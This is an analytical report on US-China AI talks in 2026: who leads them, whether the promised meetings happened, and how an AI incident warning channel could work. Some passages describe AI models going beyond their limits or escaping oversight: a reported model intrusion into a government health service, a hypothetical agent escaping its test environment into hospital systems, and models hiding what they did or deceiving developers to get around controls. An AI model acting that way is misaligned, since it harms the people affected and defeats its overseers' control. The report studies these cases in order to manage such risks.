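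Singer thinks the United States should reject any such deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. His essay also contains a reason why a deal may be unnecessary. China has begun to invest in AI safety on its own, and Shanghai AI Lab has developed tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the American AI company Anthropic, said the results resembled those his company had found. If Chinese laboratories are going to test their models anyway, Washington would be making concessions for something it would have got without them. Worse, it would give Beijing a reason to hold back safety measures until it was offered something in return.

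MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) raise another objection in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary. They say the United States should not even contemplate trading better chips for Chinese limits on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Almost all of China's models are open-source, and Beijing would see such pressure as a backdoor attempt to hold back its industry. Washington would also be asking for limits it doesn't ask of its own companies, since current US policy encourages open models.

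To my mind the biggest problem is a different one, that the two halves of the bargain are so unlike each other.

Customs officers can count chips, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a laboratory has followed a safety procedure. The United States also could not take back shipped chips if China later dropped its commitments. Rented computing power would be better to trade, because the data centre's owner can cut off a customer the same day, but the November rule restricts that kind of access.

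### Talks that are not a negotiation

MacCarthy and Schonander go further and argue that the AI talks should not be a negotiation. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share what they know about testing models and reducing risks, without trading concessions. They call this approach "parallel", a term they borrow from Matt Sheehan of Carnegie. Each government would adopt safety measures because it thought them sensible, and would keep them whatever the other did.

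Their model is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons. They say each country decided independently to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, favors agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo has suggested a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both men are asking too much of the next phase, though they agree with McGuire that export controls should stay out of the safety talks.

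The Brookings view suits the September clauses well, since "exchange views" describes a discussion better than a deal in which each side's commitments depend on the other's. If the measures are parallel, a lapse by China doesn't excuse one by the United States, so it makes sense for outsiders to keep a separate record for each country.

But parallel action can only deliver what each government already wants to do, and it may still lead to bargaining. If the Americans explain their test methods at three meetings in a row and hear little back, someone in Washington will ask why they should continue, and the exchange will again depend on diffuse reciprocity. USTR's June notice also casts doubt on talks without leverage. It says that lawsuits at the World Trade Organization and "high-level dialogues" had failed to secure significant changes in China's economic policy. The comparison is not entirely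 fair, because sharing a way to test a model is a much smaller request than reforming an economy.

### Easy promises and hard ones

Scholars of international agreements have disagreed since the 1990s about how encouraging it is when governments keep their pledges. That disagreement would apply even if the United States and China kept every AI pledge they made in 2026.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in "On Compliance" (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that states mostly try to keep their agreements. When states fail, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity to do what they promised, or the time it takes to make changes at home, and deliberate cheating is rarer. The remedy is therefore clearer rules, more openness and practical help rather than punishment, which does little good.

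George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" They accepted that compliance was generally high but thought this was often because the promises were undemanding. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Shallow agreements need no enforcement because nobody is tempted to break them, but deep ones tempt states to cheat and so need a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain.

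On the AI Dialogue, Downs and his colleagues have the stronger argument. Bessent and He were meeting on trade anyway, and adding AI to the agenda took a few hours. A perfect attendance record would show that both governments were still willing to talk, but it would be almost no evidence of whether either had changed how it develops or uses AI. By the same measure, the tariff cuts are deeper, because each country has to give up revenue and expose some of its producers to competition. Their lateness is a poor reason to think trade diplomacy is going worse than AI diplomacy. The Chayeses would add that domestic legal procedures alone may explain the delay.

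The incident channel is harder to classify. Agreeing to establish it required little, but using it could be very damaging, because a government that reported a serious accident would be revealing a weakness to its main rival, perhaps before it had told its own public. Downs and his colleagues would expect that government to stay silent unless it faced a penalty for doing so, and the September texts set none.

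The Chayeses would point to more ordinary failures, which would probably occur first. Berkowitz noted that it is unclear what notifications each side would give the other, so two honest officials could disagree about whether an incident required a warning. A ministry also can't report an accident that a private laboratory has hidden from it. Defining "incident" and requiring companies to report incidents to their own government would solve most of these problems, and outsiders could check whether both had been done. If a serious accident still went unreported after the two governments had taken these steps, deliberate silence would become the more likely explanation.

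## Which officials are responsible and whether they have met

Neither government's September list names a ministry or an official for any of the AI pledges. Outsiders have to infer who is responsible from who attended the talks, who announced them and what unnamed officials told reporters. The earlier round of talks, in Geneva, is easier to reconstruct because both governments named the leaders of their delegations.

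### Geneva, May 2024

The delegations met on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's security staff, and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese delegation. Geopolitechs lists four supporting agencies on the Chinese side: the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and the National Development and Reform Commission, which is the state planning agency.

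Beijing sent the Foreign Ministry department that handles relations with Washington, although the ministry also has an arms control department that handles some AI issues, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In Geopolitechs' view, China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship, much as the two countries had once used talks on climate. The Americans had come to discuss AI as a security technology and how people might misuse it.

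The Americans also raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to US controls on AI chips. China wanted the United Nations at the centre of writing global rules, which the United States would not endorse. Afterwards, Washington described an open line on AI risk as part of "responsibly managing competition", while Beijing stressed carrying out what the two presidents had agreed near San Francisco the previous November. Both delegations could have achieved their aims without much discussion between them.

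In August 2024 the two governments agreed to hold a second round at a suitable time, but they never did. Biden left office in January 2025, and neither the channel nor Center's post continued under the next administration.

Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing, since generalists from the NSC and the diplomatic service ran the channel, rather than an institution with technical knowledge of advanced models and authority over them. This explanation has some merit, because NSC directors usually leave with their president, and with the envoy's post gone too, nobody on the American side was still responsible for arranging the next meeting. The US AI Safety Institute, by contrast, belonged to a standing agency in the Commerce Department and still exists under another name.

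But staffing can't be the whole explanation. A technical agency might have preserved the notes from the Geneva meeting, but it could not have made White House officials want another one. The channel had already gone eight months without a second meeting under the administration that opened it. The next administration was lukewarm about reviving it, according to Geopolitechs, and its dealings with China on AI centred on chips and computing power.

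### Who has the job in 2026

In 2026 the talks moved from diplomats to economic officials, though at first the only evidence was second-hand. On 6 May the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Bessent was leading for the United States and that Beijing had not yet designated his counterpart, according to Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026). The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, which relays the same report, adds that China had so far involved Liao Min, a vice finance minister. In July Reuters' sources, five of them according to Quartz (2026), named Bessent again. Quartz adds that the dates, participants and agenda had not been settled.

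Official confirmation came with the New York session on Sunday 20 September, when Bessent and He Lifeng led the delegations and Greer also took part, China Daily reported. Only the last sentence of its report mentions AI. *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing". Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) still treated the dialogue as something the two governments hoped for.

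Four days later, Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong said that the two sides had held "their first dialogue on AI" under the economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). His statement is the closest thing to an official assignment in the public record, because it puts the September talks under a mechanism with a known lead on each side. It also explains how the Commerce Ministry could call them the first, since the Foreign Ministry had run the Geneva talks under a different arrangement. But He Yadong did not say that all later AI talks would be held under the same mechanism, and the White House's fact sheet doesn't specify one for them.

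| Official or body | Role in the 2026 AI talks | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent, US Treasury Secretary | Leads the consultations that included the September AI session | Official |
| Scott Bessent | Leads the AI talks in their own right | Unnamed sources, in May and July |
| He Lifeng, Chinese vice premier | Leads the same consultations for China | Official |
| Jamieson Greer, US Trade Representative | Took part in the September consultations | Official |
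| Liao Min, Chinese vice finance minister | Took part in early contacts | Unnamed sources, in May |
| China's Commerce Ministry | Announced that the first dialogue had taken place | Official, but it has not said that it runs the talks |
| China's Foreign Ministry | Answers press questions about the dialogue | Official; any role inside the talks is unstated |
| US State Department | Unknown | None |
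| US Commerce Department, including its AI testing centre | Unknown | None |
| China's science and industry ministries and the CAC | Unknown, though all three supported the Geneva talks | None |

The unknowns matter because most of the expertise is in those agencies. The AI testing centre in the table is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute. Asia Society says it has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models, but the agreements are voluntary and CAISI cannot stop a release. In April the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing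 its evaluations.

Other American agencies have relevant expertise. The National Security Agency understands offensive and defensive hacking, but including an intelligence agency in a first meeting with China would be awkward. The Energy Department's nuclear security arm has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since 2024. The State Department's arms control bureau would be the natural choice to handle talks about military stability, though Asia Society doubts that an arms control framework would work for commercial products.

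China has no equivalent of CAISI. The CAC requires developers of large language models to pass security assessments, MIIT sets technical standards, and a vice minister of science and technology has represented China at AI safety meetings abroad. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing institutes. It does no testing itself, though several of its members do. China would therefore have to choose an office to deal with CAISI before the two governments' testers could contact each other directly.

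### Telling a real assignment from a nominal one

Each side needs at least a named official, because a lead without a counterpart has nobody to contact. Bessent had no counterpart in early May, but He Lifeng has since taken that role. A named official may still do little, and the public record connects both men to AI only through the trade talks they already ran. The two countries set up a Board of Investment in the same months, and Cory Combs of the research firm Trivium China says in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Bessent will chair it. By contrast, neither September list names a chair for the AI Dialogue.

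A written mandate would be stronger evidence. It would set out what the lead may discuss, which agencies must help and who settles disputes between them. It might be a presidential memorandum in Washington and a notice from the State Council, China's cabinet, in Beijing. Without one, Bessent would have to ask the Commerce Department for CAISI's testers as a favour, and his successor might not ask.

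Technical staff and a budget for the Dialogue would be harder to fake than an official's title. The Treasury has a chief AI officer, Paras Malik, but his remarks in a Treasury press release are about how financial firms adopt AI. A job advertisement for a person to run the Dialogue would be a good sign, as would a line for it in a budget request to Congress. Such evidence is mostly available for the American side, because Chinese ministries publish their budgets in categories too broad to show spending on one set of talks.

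The Geneva channel did not outlast the officials responsible for it, and nobody can know whether Bessent's AI assignment would outlast him until he leaves. If he resigned, somebody would have to take over the trade talks, because a truce and tariff cuts depend on them. The next Treasury secretary might also take over the AI talks, or might decide that they belonged at the State Department.

### What a Treasury lead gains and costs

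The Treasury is an odd choice to lead talks on AI safety because, as Asia Society notes, it has not traditionally had a major role in AI. Bessent became interested in AI through its risks to banks. He was already worried about how a serious outage would affect payments, and models such as Anthropic's Mythos made that concern more pressing in the spring of 2026, according to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*. The Treasury has since worked with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses in their software, Lawder reported for Reuters in May. Bessent therefore knows this kind of AI risk well, and China's banks presumably face it too.

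His main advantage is access. He is close to Trump, and He Lifeng sits on the Politburo, so both can take a proposal near the top of their governments. They also talk often, so they could raise AI without arranging a separate meeting. On investment, Combs thinks the Treasury is slightly less quick than other agencies to dismiss the economic benefits of dealing with China. That attitude could also help in talks on AI, an area where many in Washington would rather not deal with China at all.

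The drawbacks are considerable, though. Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that will want to take part. He also doesn't control the decisions China cares about most. Lawder reports that when asked in May about sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Bessent said he had no knowledge of the approvals and that they were a matter for the Commerce Department. The Commerce Department also issued the November rule on remote access to computing power. Chinese negotiators might reasonably question how much Bessent can promise.

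He Lifeng's authority is limited in the same way. His portfolio covers finance, domestic commerce and trade with the United States. Two other vice premiers, Ding Xuexiang and Zhang Guoqing, oversee science and technology and MIIT, respectively. The CAC answers to a Party commission in which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds a senior position. The two leads can agree that their countries should compare tests, but neither supervises the people who run them.

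The AI talks also depend on the trade relationship. The trade truce is due to expire in January 2027, according to Sedensky (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*. If the truce collapses, the AI talks have no other known channel. Even when trade relations are good, they compete for time with soybeans and rare earths.

A Treasury lead still looks better than no talks, which was the likely alternative. None of the technical agencies had the standing to open a channel with Beijing, and the State Department's last channel had lapsed. The arrangement produces meetings but gives them little content, so it matters who joins Bessent. Including Fall or another CAISI official would be a better sign than including a second Treasury aide. On the Chinese side, Asia Society will be watching for Zeng Yi, a respected AI safety scientist who heads an institute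 in Beijing.

### The agenda Bessent set out on 10 November

Bessent gave his fullest public account of the talks at a gala dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, nine days before the Shenzhen summit. He said that the United States had begun the dialogue at Trump's direction, to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He then set out what he expected it to cover, as ChinaTechNews and Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reported:

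- an exchange of best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release;
- an exchange of best practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology;
- a direct channel for each country to alert the other to serious incidents.

The Treasury released the prepared text, so this is an official statement of what Washington wanted, though "expect" makes it a forecast rather than a promise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted a week later that China's own September summary did not list pre-release testing or human judgment. Reports also differed on how far the Dialogue had progressed. Newsroom America reported that Bessent said it had begun. In a Xinhua report, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, Shi and Liu (2026) wrote that he said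 the two countries were "currently establishing" it, more than six weeks after the White House had called it established.

Cooperating on pre-release testing is harder than it sounds because the two countries test for different reasons and under different rules. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before release, so that security agencies and CAISI can measure its hacking abilities. The benchmark is classified, so American officials can hardly share it with China. Chinese developers, by contrast, must submit to assessments by the CAC. The CAC's job includes policing what people read and write online, and an American delegation would have little use for its advice on that.

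There is some common ground. In 2025 a Chinese standards committee published a second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which grades risks and covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control over AI. The document is public, so American testers can ask about specific parts of it. But Bessent might not see the exchange as mutual. He told CNBC in May that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the talks, and that he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead in AI. He may have been speaking to an American audience, but Chinese officials could also see the interview.

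Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, discussed the November agenda in an article titled *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Someone connected to the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The article suggests three, without attributing them to that person: agreeing on how to classify and grade AI risks, settling the rules for reporting incidents, and bringing more countries into the discussion. Only incident reporting is clearly on Bessent's list too. Grading risks would fit well with comparing tests, since a tester needs to know what counts as dangerous. Trump's hostility to global rules would be an obstacle to bringing in more countries.

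### Whether the November exchange took place

News searches in English and Chinese in early December found no report of a separate AI exchange in November, and nothing about its status dated after 24 November. The promise may still have been kept, because the US Treasury or China's Commerce Ministry might have posted a short notice online that the news never covered. Their websites are the place to check, and the Chinese search term is 中美人工智能对话 ("China-US AI dialogue").

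On 16 November a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning whether an American agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains would affect the coming summit. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026), from the state-run China News Service, reports that she replied that AI should benefit all humanity and that the two sides were in touch about the presidents' meeting. She gave no date for an AI exchange, and EconoTimes wrote the next day that neither government had announced one.

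The lack of an advance date is only weak evidence against a meeting, because Beijing was just as guarded before the New York session. On 7 September, less than two weeks before that session, the Chinese side would say only that the two countries were in communication on AI, according to the headline of *中美将举行人工智能对话* (李, 2026). The lack of any report afterwards is somewhat stronger evidence. Xinhua reported the New York AI talks within a day, so if officials had met at the end of November and followed the same practice, the news should have been out by the first days of December. A separate exchange is therefore less likely than not, but there is too little evidence to be confident.

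The published wording also lets either government say that the Shenzhen summit counted as the exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the new dialogue, and on his return he described the understanding on military decisions, according to a Reuters story in Military Times. The Chinese news site Caixin reported in a 19 November headline that Xi told Trump their countries should keep AI under human control, so the presidents evidently discussed the subject. Yet five days later, a picture caption in 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on the same site, still described the next dialogue as set for November, so the site's editors apparently did not count the summit as that dialogue.

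A fair rule is that the exchange needs officials from both governments talking to each other about AI, on a date in November that at least one government has confirmed and the other has not disputed. Applied to the contacts that are known, and to some that might yet emerge, it gives these results:

| Contact | Would it count? |
|---|---|
| Greer's video call with He Lifeng early in November | No. Sedensky's report of both sides' accounts mentions farm goods, minerals and trade restrictions, but not AI |
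| The Board of Trade's first meeting on 13 November | No. Its business is trade in non-sensitive goods |
| Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November | Only on a loose reading, since AI was one topic among many |
| Bessent and He, or their deputies, discussing AI on the margins of the summit | Yes, if either government said so |
| A video call between CAISI and a Chinese testing institute | Yes, if both governments had sent them |
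| A conference of academics or company researchers | No. They cannot speak for their governments |
| Letters about the agenda for a later meeting | No. That is preparation |

It is hard to decide whether the Shenzhen meeting counts. If it does, the two governments kept their promise, but without having to prepare anything on AI, and they left the questions postponed from September unanswered. It would be more accurate to record that the leaders discussed AI in November and that a working exchange is unconfirmed. If officials then hold one around the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, it will be two weeks late, but that would matter less than whether they brought anyone who tests models.

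### What a count of meetings leaves out

Between May and November 2026 the two governments met on AI once, at the New York session. The count rises to four if it includes the three summits where AI came up.

The number of meetings is a poor measure of progress, because officials can meet as often as they like without agreeing on anything. The public evidence isn't good enough to credit the 2024 Geneva meeting with the presidents' nuclear statement six months later, or to call the meeting a failure. If journalists and analysts treat each meeting as progress, a government can get credit for cooperation by scheduling another one.

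Attendance is worth recording because a run of missed meetings would show that follow-through had stopped, but it is more useful to record what each meeting produced that the next can build on. Before the New York session, the analyst Paul Triolo told Reuters that the two sides were unlikely to solve any major problem and would probably try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model, the Washington Examiner reported. Neither government's September list contains such a definition. Outsiders could read and criticise even a one-page agreed definition, and testers in both countries could use it.

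## How an AI incident warning channel works and how it could be checked

The incident channel is the most practical of the AI pledges the two governments made in 2026. If an AI system in one country were causing harm in the other, or were about to, an official in the first country would warn an official in the second. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that rivals take to make their actions clearer and avoid escalating by accident. She notes that it has no enforcement or verification mechanism, so outsiders have to judge it by any public signs that it is being maintained and used.

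### The channel's status

Bessent proposed the channel to He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported that he called it a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The next day Stanciuc wrote that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. Beijing had accepted by the end of the week, but neither government's list included the national-security condition. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that Bessent gave a third description on 10 November, in which either government could quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its models.

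These descriptions cover different incidents. Suppose criminals in Ohio download a Chinese open model, modify it and use it to shut down a port in Shanghai. That could well affect China's national security, so the September proposal covers it. Under Bessent's November description, it's unclear whose model it is, and each government could expect the other to call. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagined China learning that an advanced model at a laboratory in a third country was behaving strangely, when Beijing and Washington might have only minutes to respond together. The November description would leave that case out.

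On 17 November EconoTimes wrote that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what would qualify for a warning or what either side should do after one. So the channel was still a plan just before the Shenzhen summit, and it is unclear whether the summit advanced it.

### One warning, from the alarm to the response

A warning has to pass through six steps, and it can stall at any of them.

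1. **A developer notices.** Its staff may not be watching, or the model may hide what it has done. OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, EconoTimes reported, though the company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, writes that some of that year's breaches by advanced models came to light only months later.
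2. **The developer tells its government.** It may hold back for fear of lawsuits, or not know whom to call. Neither government has named an office that would take such reports for the channel.
3. **An official judges the report against a threshold.** The two countries have published none. Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* EconoTimes summarises, argues that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical fault as an attack.
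4. **Someone authorises the message.** Washington spreads national-security policy on AI across the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, according to Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. They also quote the China scholar Carla Freeman, who says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Neither government has said who may send a warning.
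5. **The other side receives it and acknowledges it.** Someone has to be awake, read the language and be sure who sent it, since an unexpected message about hackers can look like the work of hackers. The two governments have not said whether the channel would be a telephone, a secure text link or an email address.
6. **Both sides act.** The sender shuts the system down while the receiver disconnects whatever the system has reached. The receiver may not believe the message, or may have no quick way to contact the people running the affected computers. The governments have published no duties for this step.

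Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would provide most of what is missing. It would agree on definitions of AI incidents, set the procedure for notifying the other side, and review each incident afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both sides get practical benefits.

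### What each government hears from its own developers

Both countries already have rules that make some companies report incidents, but with very different deadlines and scope.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
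| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers of advanced models | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| US federal cyber reporting act of 2022 | Operators of critical infrastructure, such as large hospitals | Substantial cyber incidents | 72 hours, once the final rule is in force |
| China's national cybersecurity incident measures, in force since November 2025 | Anyone operating a network in China | Incidents in the top three of four grades of severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others |
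| China's generative AI measures of 2023 | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Illegal content and illegal use | None stated |

SB 53 counts four things as critical safety incidents. The first is access to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The third is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

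Reports under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office may forward them to the federal government but does not have to, so even a report filed on time could fail to reach federal officials. The federal government relies largely on developers' goodwill to learn of incidents. Al-Sayed argues that a government-to-government channel is pointless unless governments also regulate the companies, because the companies have the information.

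China's rules require much faster reporting. A company can report what it knows within the deadline and add the cause later. A provincial office of the CAC, the internet regulator, then has an hour to pass the more serious cases to its national headquarters. But the rules grade incidents by outages, leaked data and money lost, not by what an AI model did. They also define an incident partly by its harm to the state, society or the economy, which most naturally means China's.

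Both sets of rules are therefore weak on incidents that start at home and do damage abroad. If an American developer's agent scrambled a Chinese hospital's appointments but hurt nobody, the developer might have nothing to report under SB 53 unless the agent had also deceived the developer. A Chinese developer whose agent damaged only American hospitals could argue that the incident had not harmed China.

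### A weekend in the hospitals

Suppose an American company leaves an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, to test software overnight. The agent escapes the test environment and spreads from the company's servers into the booking and laboratory systems of three hospitals in Guangzhou. The times below are invented and given in Washington time, which is 13 hours behind Beijing in winter.

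| Step | With a published threshold and staffed desks | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's software raises an alarm | Friday 22:10 | Friday 22:10 |
| An engineer confirms that the agent is in the hospitals | Friday 22:40 | Friday 22:40 |
| The developer contacts the government | Friday 23:10 | Saturday 10:00, after its lawyers have debated whether it must |
| An official reads the report | Friday 23:10 | Monday 08:30, when the office opens |
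| Officials decide that it warrants a warning | Friday 23:25 | Monday 16:00, after four agencies have met |
| Washington sends the message | Friday 23:40 | Monday 17:00 |
| Beijing acknowledges it | Friday 23:45 | Monday 20:00, which is 09:00 on Tuesday in Beijing |

The warning takes an hour and 35 minutes in the first version and almost 70 hours in the second. Unstaffed desks account for 49 and a half of those hours, nearly all in Washington. The undefined threshold adds almost 19 more, because first the lawyers and then the officials argue about whether the incident counts.

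Meanwhile, if the hospitals themselves noticed a serious intrusion at 2 p.m. on Saturday, Beijing time, Chinese rules would require them to report it by 6 p.m. Beijing would then know that something on American servers was disabling Chinese hospitals, and it would wait another 63 hours for an explanation. By then, officials might have decided that it was an attack. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, whose proposal for a military AI hotline Baptista and Chen describe, wants governments to be able to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. A one-line message of that kind on Friday night would have helped more than a full technical account on Monday.

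If the agent had been Chinese and the hospitals American, the delays would probably have come at different stages. The CAC might have known within hours, if the developer had accepted that the rules applied. But if Freeman is right about how Chinese officials work, the report could then have waited for days while the leadership decided what to say.

### Earlier hotlines and whether anyone answered

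The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. The Soviet ambassador, as Ruhl retells it, recalled handing urgent telegrams to a messenger and praying that he would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. The hotline was a teleprinter rather than a telephone, so leaders had a written text to translate and think over. Operators tested it every hour.

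On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, the United States used the hotline for a purpose close to that of an AI warning. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it. He told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over the hotline that the planes were going only to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. The Soviets could have mistaken the flight for an American entry into the war. Nobody can know whether they would have, but the message reached them in time to affect how they interpreted the flight.

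A further agreement in 1971 defined which incidents had to be reported. Each side promised to tell the other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or other unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. Officials did not need to know the cause before they called, and the definition was public. Ruhl proposes a similar agreement for AI, which could also require notice of major training runs.

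In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, staffed around the clock. The centers mostly handle routine notices on standard forms, such as advance word of a missile launch. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023, when Russia suspended its participation. Because staff use the line routinely, they know how it works before they need it for anything urgent. But Al-Sayed thinks the comparison is limited because the governments were reporting on their own weapons.

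The centres also give some idea of how a channel for computer incidents might fare. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use them for questions about serious cyber incidents. The first publicly known use was in October 2016, when the Obama administration complained about Russian interference in the US election. That message accused the other government, and an accusation is much easier to send than a warning about one's own mistake.

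The US-China record is poorer. Ruhl lists two publicly known crisis lines, one between the capitals from 1998 and one between the militaries from 2008. The 2015 cyber agreement provided for another on cybercrime. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American officials spent hours phoning Chinese counterparts who did not pick up. In February 2023, after a US jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China refused a request from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, to speak to his counterpart. China later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

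The US-China military line seems to have eased tensions at least once, in a 2020 case that Ruhl cites. American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise American attack, and General Mark Milley reportedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if one were coming.

The balloon incident is the most worrying precedent for the AI channel. China refused to talk even though its own balloon had gone astray and it was the side with something to explain. An AI channel depends on the country whose system has gone wrong being willing to talk. A new line would not help much unless Beijing had decided beforehand that its duty officers could answer, or at least acknowledge a message, without waiting for the leadership.

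### The military memorandum

The two militaries might address this in the crisis-communication memorandum they promised in September. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes China's one-page summit statement as light on details, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) does not say whether the memorandum would cover AI.

Officials from both militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, who handles China policy at the Pentagon, led the US side and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese side, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). They discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. In a statement published as Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), China's defence ministry said they had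 discussed how to carry out what the presidents had agreed. Neither account mentions the memorandum.

The memorandum was still unsigned in mid-November. On 15 November, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), an article in the Russian magazine *Profil* citing the South China Morning Post, reported that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks, which the two sides were trying to finish before the Shenzhen summit. The report is second-hand and rests on unnamed sources, but it suggests that delays do not always come from Beijing.

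A signature would count as follow-through on the September promise, but it would not guarantee that anyone answers. The two militaries already have a 2014 memorandum on notifying each other of major activities, and they added an annex on crisis communication in 2015. Beijing still turned down Austin's call seven years later. The new text would be more useful if it set a time limit for acknowledging a message and authorized a named duty office to send the acknowledgment.

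Godek and Elmgren propose that existing military channels handle incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as a stray drone, and that the new dialogue handle other incidents. This division makes sense, but an official may not know at first whether an AI agent in a hospital's systems came from a company or an army. The officials running each channel would therefore need a rule for passing messages to the other.

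### Warnings that expose the sender or deceive the receiver

Besides being embarrassing, a warning may show the sender's main rival how to exploit the failure. In the hospital case, a full account would describe the software flaw that let the agent in, and American hospitals may run the same software. The worry has some basis. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule was helping Chinese state hackers. The same rules bar people who discover an undisclosed flaw from sharing it with foreigners other than the product's maker, so Chinese engineers might be unable to warn an American hospital directly.

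But a useful first warning only has to identify the affected systems and the network addresses involved, and say that nobody ordered the intrusion. A hospital can disconnect its computers without knowing which flaw the agent used, so the details can wait until the flaw is fixed. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with "selective sharing", meaning limited information about incidents of concern, some of it already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Once hospitals in the other country are failing, the incident is already widely known anyway. This argument is weaker for near misses, which a government can keep secret without immediate consequences, so neither side is likely to report many of them.

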